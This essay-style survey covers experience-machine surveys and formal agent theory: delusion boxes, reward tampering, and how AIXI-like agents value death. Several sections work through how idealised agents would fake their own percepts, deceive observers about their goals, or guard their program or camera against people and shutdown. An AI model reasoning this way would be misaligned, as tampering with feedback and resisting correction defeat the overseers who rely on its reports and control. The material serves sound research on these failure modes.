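Reversing the story would not change people's choices if they cared only about reality, and most of them would stay in the machine if they cared only about keeping the life they have.

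| Version of the story | Condition for choosing reality | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's own | $w + s > g$ | 84% |
| Reversed, no details | $w > g + s$ | 54% |
| Reversed, prison outside | $w > g + s$, with $g$ large | 13% |
| Reversed, Monaco outside | $w > g + s$, with $g$ probably negative | 50% |
| For a stranger, machine more enjoyable | $w > g$ | about 45% |
| For a stranger, equal enjoyment | $w > 0$ | 90% |

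The Monaco result is the most striking of de Brigard's three. A millionaire's life there would be real and presumably enjoyable, so people who cared about either reality or enjoyment should have chosen to leave the machine, but half the participants chose to stay. De Brigard attributes such results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, and concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's story isn't evidence that people value reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a further explanation.

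This conclusion seems too strong. If nobody gave reality any weight, so that $w$ was zero for everyone, only people who positively liked change would leave for an equally enjoyable life outside, and all of them should also have accepted Nozick's more enjoyable machine. But only 16% of Weijers's students accepted it, while 54% of de Brigard's left. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different and de Brigard's students had to guess what life outside was like. There were also only 24 of them, so the 54% is compatible with a true figure from about 35% to 72%. Still, the results look more like a mixture of the two motives than status quo bias alone.

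Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story replaces a status quo bias towards reality with one towards the machine. Weijers's solution was to ask students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither is the status quo. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When asked what Boris should do for his own good, 54.5% of students chose the machine.

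That is far above the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer, but status quo bias explains only part of the change. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the difference into three steps. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality for the last 12.

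Rowland noticed that the story still offered Boris much more pleasure in the machine. Somebody who chose the machine for him might value reality but value pleasure more. So Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and long, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

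The encyclopedia describes this study as badly flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had partly answered this objection in a footnote. Respondents also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Respondents who thought the lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the boxes, but the overall split was far from even.

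A better objection is that choosing the real life in this version means giving up no pleasure, so anyone even slightly unsure that only pleasure matters may as well choose it. The 90% therefore shows that most people give reality some weight in judging what is good for Boris, but that weight could be tiny. It also isn't direct evidence of what the respondents want for themselves. A woman might think the machine would be best for Boris, and even for her, and still stay out of it for the sake of her patients.

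### Real people or real experiences

De Brigard's students may have stayed in the machine because of the people in it. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that someone who unplugs loses everyone they have ever known. When de Brigard told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% stayed. Smith asked a broader group in two countries a similar question that put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71% stayed.

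Weijers directly tested how much relationships matter. Each machine now held only one real person, along with simulated versions of everyone that person liked. Of 140 American adults, 42% said that they should plug in. A second group of 101 adults read the same story, but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and would never contact them again. In this group, 68% said that they should plug in.

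Many people who refuse the machine may want their actual family and friends, rather than reality in general. That would still be a world-based objective, though a narrower one than Nozick had in mind. But the change in the story also makes staying outside lonelier, so a person who cared only about experience would be more inclined to plug in too. The extra 26 percentage points are consistent with both explanations. A better comparison would keep the loneliness constant, for example by replacing the lost relatives outside with convincing actors.

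Acceptance also depends on the technology offered. In Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), 29% accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that gives pleasant experiences. According to the encyclopedia, the two cases may not be comparable, because the pill makes you feel better without giving you false perceptions of the world. Accepting the pill is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would exchange a real result for the appearance of one.

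Smith also objected that people answering a questionnaire aren't really facing such a machine. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that calm judgement is an advantage if we want to know what is valuable. But Smith has a point if we want to know what people would actually do. For artificial agents, we can also find out by writing down the utility function and calculating the best choice.

### Four agents and a delusion box

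Ring and Orseau did this for four agents with access to a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The agents plan the same way but differ in what they count as success and how much weight they give the future.

| Agent | Utility | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
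| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the environments that fit its history | Only one point, a fixed number of steps ahead |

The reward-maximising agent has the easiest decision, since its reward is one of the things the box can rewrite. Suppose it assigns probability $P(DB)$ to the existence of a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward per step it expects to get without using the box if there is one. If it tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets the maximum reward of 1, so trying is worth at least $P(DB)$. To be generous to the honest option, suppose that if there is no box, honest work would earn the maximum too. Honest work is then worth at most

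$$P(DB)\,\bar r + \big(1 - P(DB)\big)$$

The agent will therefore use the box once $P(DB)$ is greater than this sum, which rearranges to

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. At 0.9 per step, it may wait until it is 91% sure. If honest work yields the maximum, the threshold is 1, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the agent will ever use the box. These thresholds are upper limits, and because they rest on a generous assumption, an agent could well use the box sooner.

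The goal-seeking agent sounds more like something that cares about the world, but Ring and Orseau define its goal entirely in terms of observations. It also prefers to finish early. If the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal takes $n$ steps, and really doing the work takes $\ell$ steps, the agent will use the box by the time

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-\ell}$$

For instance, if the flood-gate controller needed ten steps to save the town and three to display a convincing picture of a saved town, a probability of 1 in 128 would be enough.

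The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to send itself something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, because it would sometimes predict a real river wrongly.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants surprises because each one rules out some environments it had thought possible. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely maps of the town, all with a delusion box. If each honest picture rules out half of the remaining maps, three pictures raise its utility from −1 to −1/8. Three fake pictures that it wrote itself rule out nothing, so its utility stays at −1. It might try the box briefly to learn how it works, but Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently.

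The knowledge-seeking agent would open the gate if it could learn more from a flood than from a dry street, so it doesn't care about the town. Its utility depends on the state of the world only through what it has done and perceived, so an agent with such a utility can refuse false percepts. Refusing the box rules out objectives that the false percepts would satisfy better, such as a high reward or a picture of 100 dry houses, but it doesn't show that the agent wants any particular result.

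### When the reward-maximiser can die

So far, the agents have risked nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can overwrite it. They compare the reward-maximising agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 at each step where its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the only possible change to the program is that the environment may replace it with a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The box can change the reward without hiding anything else, so the agent can give itself the maximum reward and still see its surroundings.

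While its program is intact, the reward-maximiser does best by setting its reward to 1. Once the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they have the same best policy, which is to keep the program intact.

This would give a reward-maximising flood-gate controller a reason to refuse to end itself, however many houses were at stake. With the box, it can get a reward of 1 at every step it survives, so saving 100 houses or 100,000 adds nothing to its reward. The result depends on the simpleton's reward being 0, and Ring and Orseau argue for it only when the agent already knows its environment. They think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent will end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

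The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can delude themselves only by replacing what they see, which leaves them blind to anything that might destroy them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then switch on the box. An observer who watched it before it did so would see it paying close attention to the real world, and could easily misjudge what it wanted.

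The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, because the simpleton can't learn. But it could survive for years without learning anything new, so it might accept a risk that the survival agent would refuse.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard defined utility as a score of the agent's most probable model of the world, in order to avoid self-delusion. A controller of this kind could leave the gate open and feed its camera a picture of 100 dry houses, but its history would then contain both the picture and the action that produced it. The most probable explanation of both is a flooded town, so the option scores 0.

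The utility function doesn't have to refer to a model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise, so a reward based on the full history can capture any task that a reward based on beliefs can. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent goes wrong because its utility function depends on its observations but not on the actions that produced them. A better function could give reward only when the history makes it clear that the agent has completed the task, which would give the agent a reason to keep its camera accurate.

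The choice now depends on the controller's model. Suppose the controller mistakenly gives a 51% probability to a model in which the command for loading the fake picture opens a relief channel that saves all 100 houses. Otherwise, it expects them all to flood. The command's expected utility is then 51, well below the 90 for closing the gate completely. But Hibbard's definition uses only the most probable model, so the command scores 100 and the controller chooses it. An observer who didn't know about the mistake would conclude that the controller wanted a nice picture.

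The two-pill case raises another problem, which is *when* the agent consults its model. Before you swallow pill B, your model says that your friend will die. Afterwards, it says that he is alive on another planet. Let $h$ be your history now, $a$ the choice you are considering, and $U$ the true value of what happens. Let $h'$ be the history you will later remember, and $\hat u(h')$ the value you will then believe the world has. You could try to maximise either of two things:

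$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat u(h') \mid h, a]$$

For an agent that remembers everything and reasons perfectly, the two measures are equal. It can't expect to fool itself, because it will remember having tried. Pill B breaks that condition, so it scores badly on the first measure and well on the second. An agent that maximises the second measure wants to *believe* that its friend is well. It still wants a certain state of mind, even though it calculates the measure from a detailed model of the world.

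### Reward for the world or for the signal

Hibbard's approach requires the designer to say in advance what a house is. A designer can instead let the agent infer its goal from the rewards it receives. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this leaves the goal ambiguous, and that no observation can settle the ambiguity in the designer's favour. If the designer sends a large reward whenever the town is dry, the agent may conclude that the goal is a dry town, or that the goal is for the reward to be sent.

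Cohen and Hutter explain the problem for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 depending on how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. So far, its reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can find out which one determines its reward by holding paper showing a different number in front of the camera.

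When the agent puts the paper in front of the camera, it receives the number on the paper as its reward. That refutes the idea that the box determines the reward. The opposite result can't happen, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. The agent will therefore never remember a reward that differed from what the camera saw.

Some made-up numbers show what this does to an appearance choice. Suppose the world currently rates 0.2, and honest work would raise it to 0.8. The agent could instead show its camera a piece of paper that says 1. If it thinks the two ideas about its reward equally likely, the paper is worth

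$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

so for a single step it does better to work honestly. After it has tried the paper once, it knows that the paper is worth 1, and it stops working. A tester who offered the choice before the experiment would think that the agent cared about the world, and a tester who offered it afterwards would think the opposite. The agent also has a good reason to experiment. Trying the paper costs it an expected 0.2 on that step, but has an even chance of revealing a way to earn an extra 0.2 on every later step.

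The Conversation article argues that from then on, the agent would use whatever energy it could get to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. This closely resembles Ring and Orseau's survival result, except that the agent protects its camera rather than its program.

The argument assumes that the agent isn't strongly convinced at the start that the box is what counts, can experiment without risking much reward, plans far ahead, and wants reward in the first place. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the first of the three researchers, discusses whether trained systems actually aim at reward. If training has instead produced an agent that wants the number on the box to be high, it will learn from the experiment with the paper that its reward can be wrong, but it will have no reason to hold up the paper again.

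## How formal models of agents treat death

Whether a purely percept-based controller will end itself depends on the value assigned to death, which the flood-gate examples set to 0. In the mathematical theory of ideal agents, nobody chose this value deliberately. It came from a technical feature that researchers used for years before anyone interpreted it in terms of death.

The feature appears in AIXI, an ideal reward-maximiser that no computer could run. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that turns actions into percepts. It gives every such program a prior probability of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the program's shortest description, so each extra bit halves the prior. After every percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward.

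### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Rob Bensinger (2014) explains in *Solomonoff Cartesianism* that some of these programs may produce several terms and then go on computing the next one forever. No algorithm can identify all the programs that will get stuck, so AIXI has to keep them on its list. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a *semimeasure*.

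For example, suppose the flood-gate controller has four equally likely programs left. Two predict that the river will rise, one predicts that it will fall, and one gets stuck. The controller then gives a rise 50% and a fall 25%, and the other 25% goes to no percept at all. The *semimeasure loss* is this shortfall. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

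where $\nu(e \mid ha)$ is the probability of percept $e$.

Martin and colleagues treat death as the point where percepts stop, and they interpret a semimeasure's loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. This interpretation is optional, since a program that gets stuck isn't obviously describing a death. But it can represent any schedule of risks, such as 1% today and 5% tomorrow, because some semimeasure loses exactly those amounts.

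### A death worth zero

Another way to model death is as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, where it receives the same percept, with the same reward $r^d$, forever. The designer has to choose the value of $r^d$. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats semimeasure loss exactly like a death state with $r^d = 0$.

The proof starts with an environment whose probabilities add up to less than 1 and adds a new percept, "dead". This percept has exactly the missing probability, repeats forever once it has appeared, and carries a reward of 0. The probabilities now add up to 1. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and every new term in that sum is 0, so every policy has the same value as before. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although nothing in its definition assigns that reward.

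Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, and the agent has at least one option of non-zero value, it will never choose an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it will choose such an action as soon as it has one.

Suppose the controller has ten hours left to run and expects a reward of 0.4 an hour. Staying on is worth 4 and shutting down is worth 0, so it stays on. Then a designer subtracts 1 from every hourly reward, perhaps to make a perfect hour score 0. Staying on is now worth −6 and shutting down is still worth 0, so the controller shuts itself down. The change gives the controller no new information about the town and doesn't alter how it ranks one ten-hour history against another.

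In general, adding a constant $c$ to each of $n$ future rewards adds $nc$ to the value of staying on and nothing to the value of ending. If staying on was worth $V$, the controller continues only if

$$V + nc > 0$$

so its choice reverses when the designer subtracts more than the average reward, $V/n$. In most decisions a constant makes no difference, because every option receives it the same number of times. A choice about when to stop changes that number, which is also why some trained agents learn to end their episodes early. The designer can prevent the reversal by giving the agent an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. Ten hours of death at −1 an hour are worth −10, which is worse than −6.

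Choosing certain death is very weak evidence that an agent values outcomes over its own experience, because a controller that cares only about reward will make every such choice, including pointless ones, if its rewards are all negative. Observers can't predict this from its earlier behaviour. Two controllers that differ only in whether their rewards run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0 will act identically for years if neither can end itself, then make opposite choices once they can.

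Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. Designers who feared that a system might become too capable could give it only negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was clever enough to find a way. A clever agent may get around other tripwires, which forbid it to do something, whereas this agent would want to set off the tripwire. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that it is hard to design a fairly safe way for it to end itself. The device would also fail if somebody later added a constant to the rewards.

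### Why survivors think they are safe

AIXI doesn't know its environment at the start, and it can't learn from its own death. If the true environment, $\mu$, is dangerous, AIXI considers both $\mu$ and a harmless version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. The harmless version is $\mu$ with the probabilities at each step divided by their total, so that they add up to 1.

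If the chance of death at step $k$ is $L_k$, then $\mu$ gives whatever percept arrives only $1 - L_k$ times the probability that the twin gives it. After $t$ steps, the ratio of AIXI's belief in danger to its belief in the twin is therefore

$$\frac{w_\mu(t)}{w_{\text{norm}}(t)} = \frac{w_\mu(0)}{w_{\text{norm}}(0)} \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - L_k)$$

None of the factors is greater than 1, so the ratio can fall but never rise.

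For instance, the controller might initially assign equal probability to its motor being harmless and to the motor having a 10% chance of burning out the controller at each use. After ten uses without a burnout, the probability that the motor is dangerous falls to 26%, and after fifty to about 0.5%. Only a burnout could have raised it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows tends to 0, whatever the real risk is.

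The inference is reasonable. If half of all motors were dangerous, 26% of the controllers still running after ten uses would have a dangerous one. But if every motor is dangerous, every surviving controller is wrong to think its motor is probably safe, and those that have survived longest are the most confident that it is.

An agent that avoids a danger gets no evidence about whether the danger would kill it. Martin and colleagues imagine an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the dangerous environment and an otherwise identical harmless one predict the same percepts, and the ratio of the probabilities AIXI assigns to them does not change. AIXI continues to believe that the cliff might kill it, and only an agent that takes risks and survives them comes to believe it is immortal.

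A controller that has survived fifty real dangers may no longer predict that a fatal choice will destroy it, so it might accept a risk that a new controller with the same objective would refuse. Soldiers who have survived many dangers may also become more willing to take risks.

### Giving finished histories a utility

When an agent adds up rewards, a history that stops is worth whatever the agent had received by then. In their work on general utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter remove this restriction by letting a finished history have its own utility. For example, a utility function might assign 90 to a history that stops as the gate closes, and 40 to a long one in which the controller stays on and saves 40 houses. A controller that maximises expected utility will then close the gate, even if it expects no afterlife and no satisfaction beforehand.

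Their notation has a flaw for this purpose. It defines a finished history as a string of complete pairs, each an action and the percept that followed, so if the controller's last action brings no percept, that action is left out. A controller that ended by closing the gate would then have the same finished history, and so the same utility, as one that switched itself off. This is easy to fix. The motor could send back one last percept as it starts to turn, or histories could end with an action, as Martin and colleagues allow.

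The utility function also has to be continuous, or there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a button that gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses it at step $t$. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Continuity also restricts how the agent can value death. If two histories match for enough steps before one of them ends, they must have almost the same utility. The agent therefore can't regard dying in the very distant future as just as bad as dying tomorrow.

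Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that gets stuck makes no prediction at all, so it doesn't predict that the agent will end, and they know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match real danger. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent judges each policy by the lowest expected utility it would have under any way of spreading that probability over histories that continue. Here, this value equals the *Choquet integral*.

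This approach gives a history that ends the utility of its worst possible continuation, so the designer can no longer choose the value of death. If rewards are never negative but can be 0, the worst continuation is 0 reward forever, and the agent acts just as it would if death ended its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify so much pessimism.

### One gamble, three values

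Their "perilous" environment shows how much depends on how the agent treats the missing probability. At each step, the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward. Choosing 1 is safe, but choosing 2 carries a 50% chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$ (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), so later rewards count for less.

An agent that always chooses 1 never loses any probability, so all approaches give it the same value:

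$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$$

Now take an agent that always chooses 2. Its chance of still being there to collect the reward at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. If death ends its rewards, the policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

so the agent does better to choose 1.

If the missing probability stands for ignorance, the agent assumes that the interaction continues with the worst rewards. The lowest reward in this environment is 1. The agent therefore counts on at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 whenever it collects a 2:

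$$1 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = 1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$$

Finally, the agent might condition on survival, by dividing the probabilities at each step by their total. Each reward of 2 then appears certain, and the policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2 = 2$$

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values 1 and 2/3 and note that the Choquet value is higher than 2/3. The other two values follow from the definitions. The last two columns of the table show the results if a designer subtracts 3 from every reward, so that the rewards for the choices become −2 and −1.

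| What the agent does with the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, less 3 | Always 2, less 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Assumes the worst continuing rewards | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Conditions on survival | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Only the agent in the first row changes its choice. In the other rows, the constant applies to every future that the agent counts, so it lowers the value of both policies by 3. The first agent would switch even if the rewards stayed positive. Subtracting a little over 0.5 is enough, because both policies are worth 1/2 when the rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. So when death is likely but not certain, the size of positive rewards also affects whether the agent will risk it.

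The pessimistic agent accepts more risk than an agent for which death ends rewards. Suppose the chance of stopping is $q$ instead of one half. If death ends rewards, always choosing 2 is worth $2(1-q)/(1+q)$, which is more than 1 only when $q$ is below one third. If the agent assumes the worst continuation, the same policy is worth $1 + (1-q)/(1+q)$, which is more than 1 whenever $q$ is below 1. This is because the worst continuation it considers is receiving 1 forever, which is all it would get by always choosing 1. If the list of possible rewards included 0, even if this environment never gave it, the policy's value at $q = 1/2$ would return to 2/3 and the agent would choose 1.

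### Counting only the futures one survives

An agent that conditions on survival also accepts any risk of death short of certainty, because it assigns death no value, not even 0, and averages only over the futures in which it survives. In the perilous environment, it always chooses 2 and gets one reward on average before it dies.

An agent that conditions on survival can look heroic. Suppose that closing the gate leaves the controller a 1% chance of staying on, because the battery may hold more charge than it seems to, and that if it does stay on, its camera will show 90 saved houses on average. Closing the gate partway will show it 40 for certain. A controller that counts houses seen, and values a stopped history at 0, gives full closure a value of $0.01 \times 90 = 0.9$ and closes the gate partway. If it conditions on survival, it compares 90 with 40 and closes the gate completely, at a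 99% risk of ending itself. It places no value on the town itself, and would run the same risk for any option that showed it more houses, real or faked. If full closure were certain to end the controller, there would be no surviving futures to average, and the calculation would divide zero by zero.

A designer might build this attitude into an agent without thinking about death, because dividing by the total is a standard repair for semimeasures and can improve learning. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. For some sequences of actions, this variant fails to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back as a percept. After the repair, the same predictor learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. A designer who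 made the repair only to improve predictions, and then used those predictions for planning, would have an agent that ignored its own death.

Physicists and philosophers have argued about the same calculation under the name *quantum suicide*. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997), Max Tegmark imagined a gun that measures a particle at each pull of the trigger and, with equal chances, either fires or only clicks. If just one result happens, an experimenter in front of the gun should expect to hear perhaps a click or two and then nothing. If both happen, there is always a branch in which she has heard only clicks. Tegmark thought she would become convinced of the many-worlds interpretation but could never convince anyone else.

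The philosopher David Lewis argued that being dead isn't an experience, so nobody should expect to experience it. A University of Manchester essay on Lewis discusses Schrödinger's cat, which is in a box with a poison that a decaying atom may release. According to the essay, the cat should ignore the branches in which it dies and calculate its expectations from the others. This is the same as dividing the probability of each remaining branch by the probability of survival. The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) suggests that even if we can't expect to experience death, we can perhaps fail to expect any further experiences.

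Another philosopher, Peter Lewis, used a version with an incentive to show how absurd the consequences would be. He invites you to join the cat for an hour, with a 50% chance that the poison will kill you. If you decline, there is a significant chance of a fairly bad but non-lethal punishment. Someone who counts only the branches they survive will get in, since they avoid the punishment in all of those branches. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, denies that believing in many branches commits anyone to this, because you can believe that all the branches exist and still count the ones you don't survive.

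Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argues that the reasoning fails because it overlooks changes in the total amount of consciousness. He calls the amount of consciousness in a branch its *measure*. The probability of an experience is its measure divided by the total. Normally the total doesn't change, so probability and measure rise and fall together. In front of Tegmark's gun, however, the total halves with every pull of the trigger, so the survivor has 100% of a shrinking total.

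Mallah supports this by imagining a slower death. If the bullet took several minutes to kill, half the branches would contain someone bleeding to death, and pulling the trigger would obviously have been a mistake. The survivors gain nothing when those people die. They would be in exactly the same state if the bullet had killed instantly, so Mallah concludes that an instant death would make the outcome no better.

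This is a good reason for people not to play, but it wouldn't persuade an agent that conditions on survival. Mallah assumes that the total amount of consciousness matters, whereas this agent cares about the average quality of the futures that contain it. It could agree that half its futures had disappeared and not mind. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that believers in many worlds can reject such conclusions, but only by accepting some methodological and metaphysical drawbacks. The controller would take the same gamble if there were only one world, so the dispute about physics doesn't affect its choice.

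Mallah also denies that surviving the gun is normally evidence for many worlds. If 200 people in a population of 10 billion try it once, about 100 survive whether there are many worlds or only one. This is consistent with Martin and colleagues' result that survival makes AIXI believe it is safe. A harmless motor leaves more controllers running than a dangerous one, so survival is evidence that the motor is harmless, whereas the proportion of players who survive the gun is the same on both theories.

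### The anvil problem

All these calculations assume that the agent assigns the missing probability to the right events, such as a flat battery or a falling weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI can't do this. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it can't represent an outside event changing how it computes.

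AIXI's definition assumes that the same calculation will always choose its actions. It can learn that its arm has stopped moving, but not that the calculation controlling the arm has stopped. Its hypotheses also can't include AIXI itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses don't include the true environment. This limits Martin and colleagues' results about learning, which assume that the hypotheses do include it. Their results on positive and negative rewards aren't affected, because they concern an agent that already knows its environment.

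Bensinger develops Yudkowsky's argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic, Rob B, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes adding a symbol for death that can be followed only by itself, or allowing programs that halt. Rob B replies that AIXI could then describe its death but still wouldn't expect it. A program that keeps going fits everything AIXI has perceived, and adding a rule for stopping when an anvil fills the view makes the program longer. If the rule takes 20 extra bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Both programs predict the same percepts until the anvil lands, so no earlier observation can narrow the gap.

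Rob B thinks that AIXI would see its own death much as you would see the end of the universe in this example. You have burned and cut yourself in several unlikely ways while trying to make toast, and you are asked how probable it is that the universe will cease to exist if you try again.

Xia's best reply is that AIXI doesn't need to understand death. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, it would naturally predict 2 and then endless zeros, so it can expect a sequence to fall to zero and stay there. Martin and colleagues' equivalence strengthens this reply, because endless zero rewards affect a reward-maximiser's choices exactly as death does. If a controller had seen its pictures go black when someone unplugged its camera, and its rewards fall when someone unplugged its motor, it might reasonably expect an anvil to cause both effects permanently. Rob B answers that real experience is never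 as regular as a sequence of even numbers, and that zeros in the agent's experience have always been followed by something else. The agent might even expect to move more freely without its clumsy body.

Xia also suggests training AIXI by having a supervisor punish it a little whenever it goes near a cliff, and having engineers harmlessly disable parts of it to show it what damage does. Rob B objects that this won't work well for a robot that rescues climbers, which has to go near cliffs. AIXI would also notice that the punishments came from someone pressing a button, and might test what happened at the edge when nobody was watching. If it suspected a large reward at the bottom, the supervisor would have to make it expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could ever earn.

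Some readers of the dialogue thought Rob B was asking too much. One said this sort of mistake would have maimed or killed his own children long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Another suggested that two identical AIXIs with cameras and mirrors might come to recognise each other. A third replied that this wouldn't teach either of them about death, because if one were destroyed, the survivor would see something new but its own percepts wouldn't stop. A stronger form of the suggestion was to put several computable versions of AIXI in a room, let them read one another's percepts, and drop an anvil on one. The others would read garbage from the smashed machine, and if they had worked out that they were the same kind of machine, they might avoid anvils.

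Neither side proves what AIXI would do. They seem to disagree mostly about how much an agent can learn from partial damage, and the answer probably depends on what has happened to the agent before the anvil falls. For someone watching a self-costly choice, whether the mistake is possible matters as much as how likely it is. A controller that reasoned like Rob B's AIXI might burn itself out closing the gate because it expected to enjoy the view of the town afterwards.

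Several variants of AIXI try to treat the agent as part of its world. "Reflective" AIXI considers a wider class of environments, which can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, though it still needs unlimited computing power. Orseau and Ring go furthest, in a model where the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. The agent dies when something overwrites those bits, so the model doesn't need a missing percept or a special symbol to represent death. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

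## When a goal about percepts predicts the same choices

Suppose the flood-gate controller understands that closing the gate will end it, expects no percepts afterwards, and closes the gate anyway. This choice is consistent with valuing houses, but under fairly mild conditions, another objective that depends only on the controller's own actions and percepts recommends the same choice. The two objectives also agree about every other choice the controller could face, so watching it for longer won't show which one it has.

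### Averaging over what the agent can't see

Let a *world* $w$ be a complete description of everything that happens, including the agent's history, and let $U(w)$ be the number of houses saved in it. Many worlds share a history. If the controller closes the gate and ends, for example, its history is the same whether the gate holds or buckles an hour later. *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay comparing objectives about worlds with objectives about histories, groups worlds in this way. We can then define

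$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$$

which is the average number of houses saved in the worlds that share history $h$, weighted by how likely the agent's prior makes each of them.

To compare $U$ with $V$, split the probability of a world under a policy $\pi$ into two factors:

$$P_\pi(w) = \pi(h)\,q(w)$$

Here $\pi(h)$ is the probability that the policy selects the actions in $h$ when it receives the percepts in $h$. The other factor, $q(w)$, is the probability, according to the prior, that everything else in $w$ happens if the agent takes those actions. All the worlds that share $h$ have the same $\pi(h)$, so it cancels when we ask how likely each of them is given $h$. The policy affects which histories occur, but once we know the history, the policy tells us nothing more about the world. Therefore

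$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_h P_\pi(h) \sum_{w \text{ with history } h} P(w \mid h)\,U(w) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,V(h)$$

Every policy has the same expected value under $V$ as under $U$, so the two objectives rank all policies identically.

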